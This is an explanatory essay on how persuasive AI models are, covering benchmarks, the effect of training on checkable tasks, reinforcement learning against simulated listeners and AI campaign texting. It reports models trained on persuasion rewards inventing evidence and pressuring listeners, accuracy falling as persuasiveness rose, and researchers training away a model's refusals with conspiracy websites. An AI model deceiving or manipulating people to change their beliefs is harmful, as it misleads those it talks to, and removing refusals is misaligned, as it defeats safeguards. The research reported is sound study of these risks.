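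The results on tuition fees are stronger evidence that Claude improved. When it argued for lower fees, Claude's lead over Grok 4 in the percentage of people who took its side rose from 3.6 points in August to 12.3 in November. The November figure covers only people who initially opposed the lower fees, all of whom could change sides, so every lead should be larger. But Claude's effect on the five-point scale also rose from 1.24 to 1.69 times Grok 4's, which a larger share of persuadable people doesn't obviously explain. GPT's ratio barely changed. When the models argued against the lower fees in November, however, GPT-5 did better than Claude Sonnet 4.5.

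The anchor calculation therefore suggests that some newer models were more persuasive than their predecessors, by amounts that depend heavily on the issue and the scale. It can't give a rate of progress, because there are only two waves, three months apart, and the result relies on Grok 4 behaving the same way in both.

### How much the instructions matter

A model may also seem to have stopped improving because researchers haven't found the best way to instruct it. Chen and colleagues gave half of their AI persuaders a plain instruction to persuade and the other half an instruction to use facts and evidence. Averaged over the issues in November, the effects on the percentage taking the chatbot's side were:

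| Model | Plain instruction | Instruction to use information |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| Grok 4 | 10.4 | 13.7 |

GPT-5 was as persuasive as Claude when each model was given the instruction that worked better for it. When the models were instructed to use information, GPT-5 was the least persuasive of the four. GPT-4.1 had shown a similar but smaller drop in August.

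In their first three experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues told all the models to put information first, because earlier research had found this instruction the most effective. If GPT-5.4 responds to it as GPT-5 did, the contest underestimated how persuasive GPT-5.4 can be, and the comparison with GPT-4o partly measured how well an instruction developed for older models suits a newer one. Developers work hard to find the tools and instructions that suit each new agent, but far fewer people do this for persuasion.

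The benchmark also gives reason to doubt that the most informative model persuades best. In November, GPT-5 typically wrote 1,096 words per conversation and Claude 769, but Claude was more persuasive on average. Chen and colleagues had a model rate the conversations for ten strategies. Heavy use of sources and numbers had almost no association with how much people were persuaded. Suggesting an action, such as signing a petition, had the strongest association.

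These are only correlations. A chatbot may well suggest a petition because the person has already changed their mind. But the two sets of results are compatible if volume mainly explains why AI beats people who have to type, and something else explains why one model beats another. All the leading models can already write far faster than any person, so speed gives a newer model no advantage over an older one.

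### Google's experiments on manipulation

Google DeepMind has also studied manipulation, and in March 2026 it published studies with more than 10,000 participants. When it tested successive Gemini models, it found no significant gain from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the largest effect on beliefs was still 3.6 times the odds without AI.

An odds ratio of 3.6 is a large effect. If 20% of people would have changed their minds anyway, the odds are 20 to 80, or 0.25. Multiplying by 3.6 gives odds of 0.9, so about 47% would change their minds after talking to the model. But the largest of many results is usually partly due to luck, so it is a poor guide to a trend.

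The lack of a significant difference between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro is more informative. It agrees fairly well with the benchmark by Chen and colleagues, in which Gemini's lead over Grok 4 on the minimum wage rose by only 1.5 points, which could easily be due to chance.

### A plateau or a ceiling

Newer models may look no more persuasive because a short conversation can move people only so far, and some of the contest's results suggest this limit. AI's lead over the human persuaders was 8.7 points among listeners at the 25th percentile of initial agreement and 3.7 points among those at the 75th. Even a model that argued much better than Claude Opus 4.1 would do little to move listeners who already mostly agree.

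People can also read only so much. When Hackenburg and colleagues removed the limits on speed and length, AI went from 12 claims per conversation to 37 and became 4.2 points more persuasive. If roughly tripling the number of claims again produced the same gain, another 4.2 points would require about 114 claims in 14 minutes, or one every seven or eight seconds. Few people would read them all, let alone think about them. The claims might also be untrue. The UK AI Security Institute found that the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate, and suggests that models may run out of reliable facts as they pack in more information.

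But nobody has shown where the ceiling is, and the human results don't help locate it, because no human persuaders beat AI. AI reached almost 13 points, compared with the debaters' 8.3, so the ceiling is well above what the best humans achieved. It could be at 14 points or at 30. Claude's progress on tuition fees suggests that there was still some room for improvement in late 2025, at least on that subject.

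A test with more room for improvement would use harder cases, such as listeners with strong and long-standing opinions, and would measure what they believed months later. 85% of the effect was gone by the follow-up, so a model that could make half of it last would be a far better persuader than any in the contest, even if its immediate effect were the same 12.9 points. To do that, it might have to talk to the same person repeatedly, remember what worked and plan the next conversation around it. Those skills are closer to the ones agents have been gaining quickly, and a model has almost no use for them in a single 14-minute chat.

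## What training does to persuasive skill

The argument for a reversal has two remaining premises. The first is that training on checkable tasks improves persuasion less than autonomous competence, and indirect evidence supports it fairly well. The second is that nobody trains models to persuade by comparable means. It is weaker, because researchers have already trained models by rewarding them for changing a listener's mind, and the gains were large when the listener was another AI.

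### Three possible effects

Training a model on maths and code could make it more persuasive, make it less persuasive or have no effect. If the training helps, the model should shift people's opinions further than it did before, especially those of people who argue back. If the training does harm, the model should shift opinions less, and preference training should reverse the loss. If it has no effect, the model should persuade about equally well before and after, however much its programming improves.

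The best evidence compares two versions of the same model, because a company's successive models usually differ in many other ways. The experiments closest to this mostly measure something other than persuasion.

### Outside maths and code

Training on maths and code seems to help with little besides maths and code. *Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared 18 freely downloadable models before and after reinforcement learning. For 14 of them, the practice problems were in maths, code or both. All the models, before and after, took 16 tests of maths, programming and "knowledge-intensive reasoning" in subjects such as law, medicine and finance.

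Accuracy rose by an average of 2.9 percentage points on tests in the fields a model had practised and fell by 3.2 on the other tests. Results varied widely, with one coding model gaining 30 points in its own field and losing 23 elsewhere. Eight of the 18 models got worse in the fields they had practised, and six improved in other fields. The models that had practised only maths, code or both gained 11.1 points in maths and 5.8 in programming, and lost 0.3 in the knowledge-intensive subjects.

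These models came from different teams with different methods, so Hu and colleagues also trained three copies of one small model, each on 40,000 problems in maths, code or knowledge-intensive subjects. The maths copy gained 3.1 points in maths and lost 1.8 elsewhere. A different starting model given the same maths training gained 6.5 points in maths and 1.4 elsewhere. So maths training doesn't always damage other skills, but both times it improved maths by about five points more than everything else.

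None of the 16 tests involves persuading anyone, so they bear on persuasion only indirectly. Persuasion is probably closer to law than to algebra, since it involves weighing incomplete evidence and has no fixed sequence of steps, and that would suggest little transfer. However, a model can answer legal questions badly and still persuade a jury. The models tested are also small, with at most 32 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), and most had practised in only one or two fields. The leading developers train much larger models on many more subjects.

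### Writing for a reader

Open-ended chat is closer to persuasion, because the model must write something a particular person finds useful. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (Bhaskar, Ye and Chen, 2025) found that open models trained to reason about maths did worse than ordinary chat models on WildBench, a test of varied requests from real users. Taken alone, this result seems to support the hypothesis that training on checkable tasks harms persuasive skill.

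They then changed the reward. Their models still reason at length before answering, as they would for a maths problem, but a model of human preferences scores the answer. Their best model, which has 8 billion parameters, scored 50.4 on WildBench, which runs from −100 to 100. An otherwise matching model that answered without reasoning first scored 42.0, and GPT-4o scored 46.2. The benefit was less consistent in creative writing, where reasoning raised one model's score from 83.6 to 84.3 and lowered another's from 84.2 to 80.9.

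A model can use reasoning to write better, but it seems to need some reward for the writing itself. Commercial models are trained on checkable tasks and also rewarded for their writing, so they may benefit in ways that a model trained only on maths does not. People can also enjoy an essay without changing their minds, so a higher chat score is weak evidence that a model is more persuasive.

Models that let the user switch reasoning on and off allow another comparison. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Rambling?*, had such models argue for wrong answers to factual questions, with other AI models as listeners. When the listener saw only the finished argument, reasoning first lowered the success rate of Gemini 2.5 Flash by 8.7 percentage points and of Qwen3-32B by 2.4, but raised that of Hunyuan, a small model, by 1.7. Zhao and colleagues suspect that reasoning led the persuaders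 to put conflicting material into their arguments. If so, reasoning might not be a handicap when the claim is true. The comparison also measures only the effect of reasoning just before arguing, because switching reasoning off doesn't remove whatever the model learned in training.

### OpenAI's tests with and without reasoning training

Comparing OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 is a fairer test, as they apparently share a base model and o1 was trained far more on checkable tasks. The results are dated because OpenAI has long since replaced both models, but they measure persuasion more directly than a chat score does.

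One test used ChangeMyView, a forum on Reddit where people post an opinion and invite others to talk them out of it. OpenAI had models reply to existing posts, and people graded the persuasiveness of the models' replies and of successful human replies from 1 to 5. It collected 3,000 of these evaluations. A model's percentile is the chance that a reply of its own, picked at random, got a higher grade than a random human reply. OpenAI's *o1 system card* (2024) puts GPT-4o and three versions of o1 all at roughly the 80th to 90th percentile. The difference in programming was enormous, according to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs*:

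| Model | Percentile in competitive programming | Percentile on ChangeMyView |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 11th | about 80th to 90th |
| o1-preview | 62nd | about 80th to 90th |
| o1 | 89th | about 80th to 90th |

Ars Technica reports in *OpenAI: Our models are more persuasive than 82% of Reddit users* that GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT in 2022, was at only the 38th percentile. GPT-4o had already reached the same range as o1 without reasoning training, so the rise from GPT-3.5 to o1 does not show that reasoning training made the models more persuasive.

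The range is wide enough to hide a real improvement, since a model at the 80th percentile beats the human reply four times for every loss, and one at the 90th percentile nine times. The graders also judged how persuasive an argument was, not whether it persuaded them, and a single reply gives a model no chance to use reasoning against a stubborn opponent. Still, the test does rule out a leap in persuasive writing comparable to the one in programming.

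In a second test, people read two short political messages by different models and picked the more persuasive one. The latest GPT-4o beat all three versions of o1. The full o1 came closest, winning 47.1% of the time. OpenAI tested it without its safeguards because the released version refuses to write such messages. OpenAI notes that this GPT-4o had been updated with more data on what users prefer. The extra preference training may therefore have improved persuasion at least as much as o1's reasoning training did, though OpenAI didn't test the two effects separately.

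The next reasoning model seemed similarly persuasive. OpenAI's *o3-mini system card* describes the model's arguments as about as persuasive as human writing on the same topics, but no better than those of the best human writers.

### The levers of persuasion

Some other kinds of post-training clearly make models more persuasive. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of what makes models persuasive. Members of the same group later ran the contest against debaters and canvassers. In the 2025 study, 76,977 British adults each discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models, for about nine minutes on average, and rated their agreement on a 100-point scale before and after. The models ranged from one with half a billion parameters to GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, which were among the most advanced in May 2025.

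The estimated effects, in percentage points of attitude shift, were:

| Change | Effect |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing in pretraining | +1.6 |
| Newer GPT-4o in place of an older one of the same size | +3.5 |
| Reward model picks each reply, open models | +2.3 |
| Reward model picks each reply, commercial models | +0.6 |
| Training the model to imitate successful conversations | +0.3 (could be chance) |
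| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | +2.3 |
| Giving the model information about the listener | +0.4 |

Persuasive skill rises slowly with model size, by 1.6 points for each tenfold increase in computing. The August 2024 and March 2025 versions of GPT-4o differed only in their post-training, yet the newer one moved people 3.5 points further in a direct comparison. A developer would need about 160 times as much computing to get the same gain from size. Hackenburg and colleagues couldn't see what OpenAI had changed. It might have been preference training, which would fit the results on political messages, or practice at checkable tasks, or something else.

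The researchers also tried two training methods. The first trained models to imitate the 9,000 most persuasive conversations from an earlier experiment, which made no detectable difference. The second used 56,283 conversations to train a reward model, which predicts how far a reply will shift the listener. The persuading model then drafted at least 12 replies at every turn and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This raised the effect of Llama 3.1 8B, an open model small enough to run on a laptop, from about 6 points to about 9, which matched the older GPT-4o.

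This second method, picking the best of 12 drafts, is weaker than reinforcement learning. It can find only replies that the model already writes about once in 12 tries, whereas reinforcement learning makes good replies more common and then builds on them. The gain from picking drafts is therefore better treated as a minimum for what rewarding persuasion could achieve with these models. The commercial models gained much less from this method, perhaps because their drafts are more alike.

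Models persuaded better when they made more factual claims, and each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points of additional shift. But the reward model added only 1.15 claims per conversation to the open models' output, which at 0.3 points each would account for about 0.35 of its 2.3-point gain. It must mostly have been picking replies that were better in some other way.

The post-training and instructions that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate, according to the researchers' check of 466,769 claims from the conversations. A conversation was 41–52% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model, and 36–42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month.

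None of the study's 19 models was one of OpenAI's reasoning models, so it doesn't test how practice at checkable tasks affects persuasion. It does show that persuasive skill responds to training, so if such practice does little for persuasion, the reason isn't that the skill is fixed.

### One stage at a time

In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the effects of successive kinds of post-training. They started with a version of Llama 3.1 already modified to remove most of its tendency to refuse requests. It still declined to make texts more persuasive, so they trained it on conspiracy websites until it complied. Next they trained it to imitate persuasive arguments. Finally they gave it preference training on pairs of arguments for the same claim, one of which had persuaded readers much more than the other.

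Each of 835 Americans then read texts on ten political issues. Each person's texts all came from one stage of the model, from GPT-4 or from a neutral source. The conspiracy-trained model shifted attitudes by 0.103 on the study's rating scale, and training it to imitate persuasive arguments raised the shift to 0.178. Preference training raised it only to 0.185, and that last increase could easily be due to chance.

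Hackenburg and colleagues found nearly the reverse. In their study, imitation failed and a reward based on measured persuasion worked. The results may differ because a model that starts out writing like a conspiracy blog has much more to gain from imitating decent arguments than a competent chat model does. Dalmiere and colleagues also took their preference pairs from the same collection of arguments that the model had just learned to imitate, so the model may have had little left to learn from them.

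The size of these effects is doubtful. GPT-4 moved readers no further than the neutral text did, which conflicts with most other experiments and with a supplementary analysis of the same data, where GPT-4 moved readers further at every starting attitude. But both studies used human readers or listeners, and in both, some form of training aimed at persuasion worked.

### Persuasion as a score

Reinforcement learning needs only a numerical score for each attempt, and there are several ways to score persuasion. The simplest is to ask the listener to rate a claim before and after a conversation and use the difference. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) already offers human persuaders money on this basis, at $1 for every 20 percentage points they shift their partner, up to $5. A charity could instead use the sum donated, and an advertiser could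 use whether the reader clicked.

A model trained to improve on one measure of persuasion may not do well on another. In one of OpenAI's tests, o1 played a con artist trying to get money from GPT-4o, which had just received an imaginary $100. With its safeguards on, o1 got a payment in 27% of conversations, compared with 24% without them, but it took a smaller share of the money available, 4% compared with 5%. Rewarding the number of payments would therefore have favoured the version with safeguards, even though the other version took more money.

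Companies routinely collect such scores. Dalmiere and colleagues describe earlier work by Singh and colleagues, who started with 180 million promotional tweets and picked 1.57 million pairs in which the same account had posted similar messages at about the same time and one had attracted far more likes. Singh and colleagues had a model explain the differences, then trained a smaller model on the explanations. The smaller model's texts scored higher than GPT-4's on their measure of persuasiveness. The same data could supply a reward for reinforcement learning, which this work did not use.

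Likes and clicks are poor measures of changed minds, though. A joke about a rival brand may get likes from people who already buy the product, and a misleading headline gets clicks from readers who leave at once. A model trained on clicks would learn to get them whether or not it changed anyone's mind.

### Listeners that are also models

GRPO compares several attempts at the same problem, which is harder to do when the task is persuading a person than when it is writing a program. Someone who has heard the case for a higher pension age can't unhear it, so eight attempts need eight people, and some will be more stubborn than others. Another language model can play the listener, starting from exactly the same point every time, and costs almost nothing.

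Three groups have trained small models against such listeners:

| Study | Measure of persuasion | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and You | Shift on a seven-point scale | 0.21 | 0.38 |
| Wei and colleagues | Rise in a juror's probability of guilt, from 0.1 | 0.37 | 0.86 |
| Liu and colleagues | Conversations that end in full agreement | at most 25.8% | 52.5% |

Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, trained a version of Llama with 3 billion parameters on about 2,700 claims from debating sites and similar sources. It had three rounds of messages to move a larger Llama model towards a claim, and its reward was how far that model moved. Training raised its score by a modest 0.17 points, leaving it well below GPT-4o's 0.62. It also became better at persuading two kinds of listener that weren't used in training, so what it learned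 wasn't limited to the quirks of one model.

*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to play the prosecutor in criminal trials held at London's Old Bailey between 1674 and 1913. The model gets a list of the evidence and three turns to convince a juror, played by another model. After 100 training updates, a Qwen model with 8 billion parameters raised a stubborn juror's probability of guilt from 10% to an average of 96% in trials it hadn't practised on.

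As with agents, a single reward at the end of a long conversation doesn't identify the message that worked. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, solve this by questioning the simulated listener after every reply. They ask it three yes-or-no questions, such as whether it is now more open to the proposal, and measure the probability it assigns to each answer. For example, if "yes" rises from 30% to 50% after a message and "no" falls from 60% to 40%, the difference between them rises from −0.3 to +0.1. The persuader's reward for that message is half of this 0.4 rise, 0.2, averaged with the results for the other two questions. The software then deletes the questions so they don't affect the conversation.

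With these extra rewards, a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters won full agreement in 63 of 120 test conversations, compared with 43 for the best version that Liu and colleagues trained only on outcomes. Of five models without such training, including Claude Haiku 4.5, the best won 31. The conversations covered practical topics in health care, money, work, education and personal relationships, so they are closer to everyday persuasion than a murder trial from 1804 is. But nobody can read a person's probabilities this way, so a developer training on people would have to do without the extra rewards or keep interrupting people to ask for their probabilities.

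### What the reward teaches

A reward for changing beliefs can reinforce lies as well as good arguments. In the experiment by Wei and colleagues, the prosecutor invented about one piece of evidence per trial before training and more than six afterwards when it faced a stubborn juror. After training, it also pressed the juror more bluntly, with phrases such as "I urge you to update your belief". This behaviour also appeared in tasks it hadn't been trained on, including selling a house and giving advice on nutrition.

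Some of the models' invented claims came from confusion rather than deceit. Wei and colleagues asked the models whether the claims they had invented were true of the case. As training went on, the models got worse at recognising their inventions, even though the inventions became easier to spot.

Logical argument was associated with larger shifts in belief, as was fabrication, and training reinforced whichever strategies the model found that earned reward. The researchers got the best balance between persuasiveness and honesty by telling the model which strategies were acceptable, showing it a few honest examples and subtracting points for dishonesty. That balance was comparable to those of GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5. A developer that wanted a persuasive model wouldn't necessarily have to accept a dishonest one, although the accuracy results from human listeners suggest that avoiding dishonesty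 would take deliberate effort.

### Simulated listeners and real ones

All of the gains in the table were measured on AI listeners, which can give up correct answers more easily than most people would. In *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (2025), GPT-4o abandoned about half of its correct answers to difficult exam questions after three rounds of misleading persuasion.

AI listeners are also easily swayed by length. Zhao and colleagues found that AI persuaders succeeded 46.3% of the time when they sent only their arguments and 65.8% when they included the reasoning behind them. Replacing the reasoning with the same amount of meaningless padding still gave a rate of 62.3%, and replacing it with one conclusion repeated over and over gave 70.9%. A persuader that practised on such listeners could learn to repeat itself, which would make a human listener stop reading.

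The choice of listener can matter more than the training. The untrained model in Cheng and You's experiment shifted one AI listener by 0.21 points and another by 1.34. That difference is more than six times the gain from reinforcement learning on the first listener. Cheng and You asked 45 people to check 149 conversations, and found that the listener's changes of mind were mostly reasonable in direction and size. This makes the simulation more plausible, but people may judge a listener's change of mind reasonable without being persuaded themselves.

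Liu and colleagues accept that ordinary simulated listeners tend to be either too compliant or arbitrarily stubborn, so they give theirs hidden personalities. One listener resists when a proposal threatens its sense of identity, and another resists when pressured. If the persuader uses a tactic more than twice without progress, the listener becomes permanently immune to it. The general ideas come from psychology, but the researchers chose the exact rules, and real people may not follow them.

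### The cost of real people

A leading developer could easily afford to train models on conversations with people. The main experiment by Liu and colleagues used 14,400 conversations, from 1,800 training scenarios with four attempts at each and two passes through the set. At Barnes's rate of $20 an hour for ten-minute conversations, hiring human listeners for all of them would cost $48,000. Fifty times as many conversations would cost $2.4 million.

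Noise is a bigger obstacle than price. Suppose that one way of arguing shifts people 2 points further than another on average, and that individual shifts have a standard deviation of 20 points. The number of listeners *n* needed for each way of arguing, before a 95% interval for the difference just excludes zero, comes from

1.96 × √(2 × 20² ÷ *n*) = 2

which gives *n* ≈ 770. A program can tell whether code passes its tests from one attempt. Training doesn't have to be sure about every comparison, since small errors average out over many updates, but it would learn far less from each conversation than a coding agent learns from each task.

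A reward model reduces the problem by pooling thousands of conversations into one predictor, which can then score a persuader's replies any number of times. Hackenburg and colleagues already had enough data to make one useful. But as the persuader changes, it will start to write replies unlike any the predictor was trained on, and the predictor will overrate some of them. The developer would therefore have to keep collecting new conversations.

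Lasting persuasion is even harder to reward. To train a model whose persuasive effect doesn't fade as AI's did in the 2026 contest, a developer would need to wait weeks or months for each score, find the same people again, and account for everything else they had heard in the meantime. Simulated listeners don't help much, because nobody knows how to simulate months of a person's life well enough to predict what they will still believe.

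The largest developers also have reasons not to train models to maximise belief change. A company whose released model refuses to write political messages, and which monitors its users for influence operations, as OpenAI did with o1 and o3-mini, would struggle to explain such a project. Other organisations may not share that concern. Dalmiere and colleagues overcame a model's refusals using some conspiracy websites and ordinary training software. A political consultancy or a government could do the same with any model it can download, and would start from much stronger models than Llama 3.1.

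### Why comparing companies doesn't settle it

Comparing today's models from different companies doesn't clearly show how training on checkable tasks affects persuasion. In Cheng and You's test, DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, shifted the AI listener by 1.27 points, about twice as far as GPT-4o. R1's training in reasoning may explain the difference, but the two models also differ in their pretraining data, preference training and style. If R1 wrote more, that alone might have swayed the AI listener.

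The study by Hackenburg and colleagues shows how badly such comparisons can mislead. Among models that the researchers had given identical chat training, a tenfold increase in computing reliably added 1.8 points of attitude shift. Among models that companies had trained in their own ways, the estimate was 0.3 points, with an interval from −1.2 to 1.9. Size presumably still mattered among these models, but differences in post-training were large enough to hide its effect. Those differences could just as easily hide the effect of practice at programming or produce a false one. So when Claude out-persuades GPT-5 or Grok, we can't tell from the result which part of Claude's training was responsible.

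### The weaker premise

There is fairly good evidence that training on checkable tasks improves persuasion less than autonomous competence. The gains mostly stay in maths and code, models trained only on maths are worse at chat, and o1 was no more persuasive than GPT-4o, though it was a much better programmer. The main doubt is that a ceiling in the tests or the small models' narrow training may have hidden some benefit to persuasion, but one as large as the benefit to autonomous competence would have been hard to miss.

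Wei and colleagues and Cheng and You train models to persuade with the same algorithm that DeepSeek used to train R1, so the premise that nobody is doing this by comparable means is false if "comparable" refers to the method. It may still be true of scale. The published experiments use models with a few billion parameters and at most a few thousand practice scenarios, and no leading developer has announced a large programme of this kind. But developers reveal little about what they train on, and they could be training models to persuade on a large scale without having decided to.

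Wei and colleagues point out that developers now train models for tasks such as negotiating and running a company, which also reward persuasion. An agent that runs a simulated shop has to talk its suppliers into lower prices. A program can check the shop's bank balance as easily as it can test code, so this too is reinforcement learning on a checkable task, and learning to haggle will raise the model's score.

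## Persuasion outside the laboratory

Every listener in the contest against debaters and canvassers had signed up for a study and was paid to talk. A political campaign or charity has to find people who haven't agreed to listen and get their attention, and most of them never give it. AI has reached the level of skilled humans at persuading people who have agreed to talk, but there is little sign that it has done so at influencing people who haven't. This may be partly because influencing them is a long task, of a kind that AI agents have only recently begun to manage.

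### From one conversation to a whole audience

A campaign's influence depends on four quantities:

total influence = people reached × share who engage × effect per conversation × share of the effect that lasts

Laboratory researchers pay for both reach, the number of people who receive a message, and engagement, the share of those people who reply and keep talking. They measure the effect per conversation and sometimes check months later how much of it has lasted.

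Most of the work that needs autonomous competence happens outside the conversation, and a 14-minute chat would be one step in a long project for an agent that did all of it. Somebody has to decide whom to contact, get their phone numbers, write an opening that people answer, and notice within days if they aren't answering. To make an effect last, somebody may also have to contact people again several times over a few weeks and remember what each person said.

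Because the four quantities multiply, one very small number makes the total small. Tadepalli gives figures for a campaign that used AI chatbots to text voters before the American midterm elections of November 2026. Only 1.7% of the people it targeted replied, and 10–20% of those stayed in the conversation for an hour or more. If such a campaign texts 100,000 people, 1,700 reply and between 170 and 340 stay. Suppose that everyone who stays shifts by 12.9 points, AI's average effect in the contest, and that nobody else shifts at all. The average shift over everyone texted is then between

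170 × 12.9 ÷ 100,000 = 0.02 points

and

340 × 12.9 ÷ 100,000 = 0.04 points.

If all 1,700 who replied shifted that far, the average would be 0.22 points, about a sixtieth of the laboratory effect.

Even these figures are probably too high. Campaign texts are short, and AI's effect fell to about 9.7 points when Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to brief, slow messages. That smaller effect would cut each result by a quarter. If the effect also faded to 1.9 points after some months, as it did in the contest, the average would drop to between 0.003 and 0.006.

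On the other hand, a text can influence people who never answer it. In *Efficacy of Text Messaging in Activating Hard-to-Reach Voters*, Sweeney and Visnaw tested a single text that asked inactive voters to update their registration. In Ohio, 5% of those who got it did so, compared with 4% of those who didn't, and in Rhode Island the figures were at least 10% and 9%. One more updated registration for every hundred texts is a good result, but reminding people to fill in a form is much easier than changing their opinion of a candidate.

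### How many people reply

Tadepalli takes the reply rate from CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, which also describes the method. A campaign gives a language model approved material and instructions for talking to voters. The model can then hold thousands of conversations a day and record what voters care about. Only some campaigns also use it to change minds. Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, told CBS News that he saw it as another way to make voters feel listened to.

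Other campaigns had similar results. In Wisconsin's Supreme Court election in April 2026, the group Defend Our Courts supported the liberal candidate, Chris Taylor, by using a virtual assistant to text voters the group had identified as undecided. According to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026), more than 1.1 million people got the texts and over 10,000 responded, or about 0.9%. Taylor won easily, but too few people replied for the assistant to have contributed much to her victory.

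The companies that sell these systems report more favorable figures. In NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?*, a partner at the texting firm Vector Political says the firm had sent 2.5 million texts that year and had 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, about one for every hundred texts. The same article gives a response rate of 5–10%. Both figures could be right if each person got several texts, or if many of the replies were requests to stop.

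NPR also reports that 10–20% of those who respond exchange ten or more texts. That is about as many messages as in a typical conversation in the contest, so the people who stay may get a comparable amount of argument. An hour-long text conversation need not mean an hour of attention, since someone can send ten texts in an hour while cooking dinner.

Fundraisers have tried the same approach. CMOtech reports two companies' own figures for a campaign in which nearly 71,000 texts produced a 2% response rate and 115 contributions. The companies say nearly 14% of those who engaged became donors. But 14% of the roughly 1,400 people who responded would be about 200 donors, so the companies must be counting only some respondents as engaged. The simplest measure is about one contribution per 600 texts, and some of those donors might have given without a conversation.

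Canvassers who knock on doors reach a much larger share of the people they approach. Labour Council's *Persuasive Canvassing Training* (2026), a Canadian union guide, tells campaigns to expect one door in five to open and one phone in ten to be answered. If everyone who opened the door shifted by 6.9 points, as people did in typed conversations with professional canvassers, the average shift across all doors would be 1.4 points. That is more than thirty times the 0.04 points for AI texts, though the estimate is generous to the canvassers because many people who open the door will shut it again.

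But a text costs much less than a visit. On the same assumptions, sending 100,000 AI texts would have as much effect as knocking on 1,600 to 3,200 doors. Which is cheaper depends on the price of a text and of a canvasser's time.

### Attention as the bottleneck

Simon (2026), an Oxford researcher who studies the effects of AI on society, argues in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* that persuading someone is the "easy" part and getting their attention is hard. He cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional campaign methods. AI makes the persuasion itself almost free, but the total cost falls by only a quarter to a half because campaigns still have to pay to reach people.

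Simon also thinks changing a view someone already holds is even harder. The contest gives some reason to doubt this. Among listeners who began by opposing a policy, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to human persuaders, depending on the group. But many of those listeners may have cared little about the policy, and most of the effect on agreement later faded.

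His point about attention is stronger. A campaign that raised its reply rate from 1.7% to 17% would have ten times as much influence. No improvement in argument could do the same, since ten times 12.9 is 129 points on a 100-point scale. Tappin (2025), in *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness*, argues more generally that popular content often reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical content, whereas the most persuasive messages are rarely even tens of times as persuasive as average ones. Reaching a huge audience will therefore usually add more influence than making the message highly persuasive.

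### Is the missing effect a test of transfer?

Tadepalli argues that if AI persuades well in experiments but not outside them, we should expect less of it in other tasks that are hard to evaluate, such as AI research. If the ability that lets AI beat experts in some experiments also worked in the world, he says, its effects should be visible by now, because every campaign and intelligence agency can use it, but he finds none. He calls hard-to-evaluate tasks "fuzzy", and thinks the main open question about AI is whether progress on checkable tasks will extend to them. Persuasion can help answer that question because it is a rare fuzzy task for which we can compare test results with what happens in the world.

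He relies on several kinds of evidence:

- Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements for the midterms, by a count he takes from the Wesleyan Media Project. Republicans did about 90% of the spending and lost badly.
- Late persuasion by AI should have helped Republicans to beat their polls. Instead, he says, citing the Washington Post, the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.
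- The AI text campaigns got few replies.
- In OpenAI's first report on covert influence operations that used its models, none of the five operations scored above 2 on the Breakout Scale, a six-point measure of how far such an operation spreads. Some had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

The advertisements are weak evidence about AI's skill at persuasion, because AI beat the experts in conversation and a video is a short, fixed message even if AI made it.

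Election results are weaker evidence still, because many other things affect them. Republicans might have done even worse without the advertisements. The polls could also have missed by four points because pollsters reached an unrepresentative sample of voters. Measuring the effect of AI would require comparing places or people that got AI messages with similar ones that didn't.

The text campaigns were also too small to affect the result, even if every conversation worked as well as in the laboratory. The calculation above gives an average shift of at most 0.22 points. These are points of agreement, not votes, but even a campaign that texted every voter in a state would have had an effect far smaller than the error in the polls. Few campaigns used the method, and by July the texting company Convos was working with roughly 50, half its target.

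The influence operations are better evidence, since the people behind them were willing to lie and had strong reasons to try hard. But OpenAI's reports cover only operations it caught, so any that fooled everyone would be missing. The five operations in the first report also used models that are now very old.

A deeper problem is that Tadepalli's evidence concerns a different gap from the one in his conclusion. He shows that success in experiments hasn't carried over to the field. This would tell us about training on checkable tasks only if that training had produced the success in experiments, and it probably didn't. GPT-4o was already very persuasive before developers scaled up such training, and newer models have improved only a little on it. Most of the people in the text campaigns also never read an argument that AI had written for them, so their silence is weak evidence of how well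 AI can argue.

These objections don't undermine Tadepalli's narrower claim that experiments make persuasion unusually easy. Participants give their full attention, and he suspects that people willing to take part don't hold their opinions very strongly. None of the cases he collects shows that AI has moved public opinion on a large scale.

### A broader definition of persuasion

Estimates of AI's persuasive ability depend on the definition of persuasion as much as on the evidence. Linch, writing for the research organisation Forethought in October 2026, counts almost any deliberate social influence as persuasion, including building relationships, seizing attention, shaping what a whole community believes, and deceiving people. Linch's best guess is that AI's ability in this broad sense is between the median human's and the median professional's at their own job, such as a salesperson making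 sales. Peak human ability, such as Bill Clinton's when discussing politics in person, is a tier above that.

Linch accepts that AI beats experts at narrow tasks in contrived settings, but gives more weight to how rarely it seems to influence people elsewhere. By this estimate, AI has not reached skilled human level at persuasion in general, so the persuasion-first profile would so far be true only of typed conversations.

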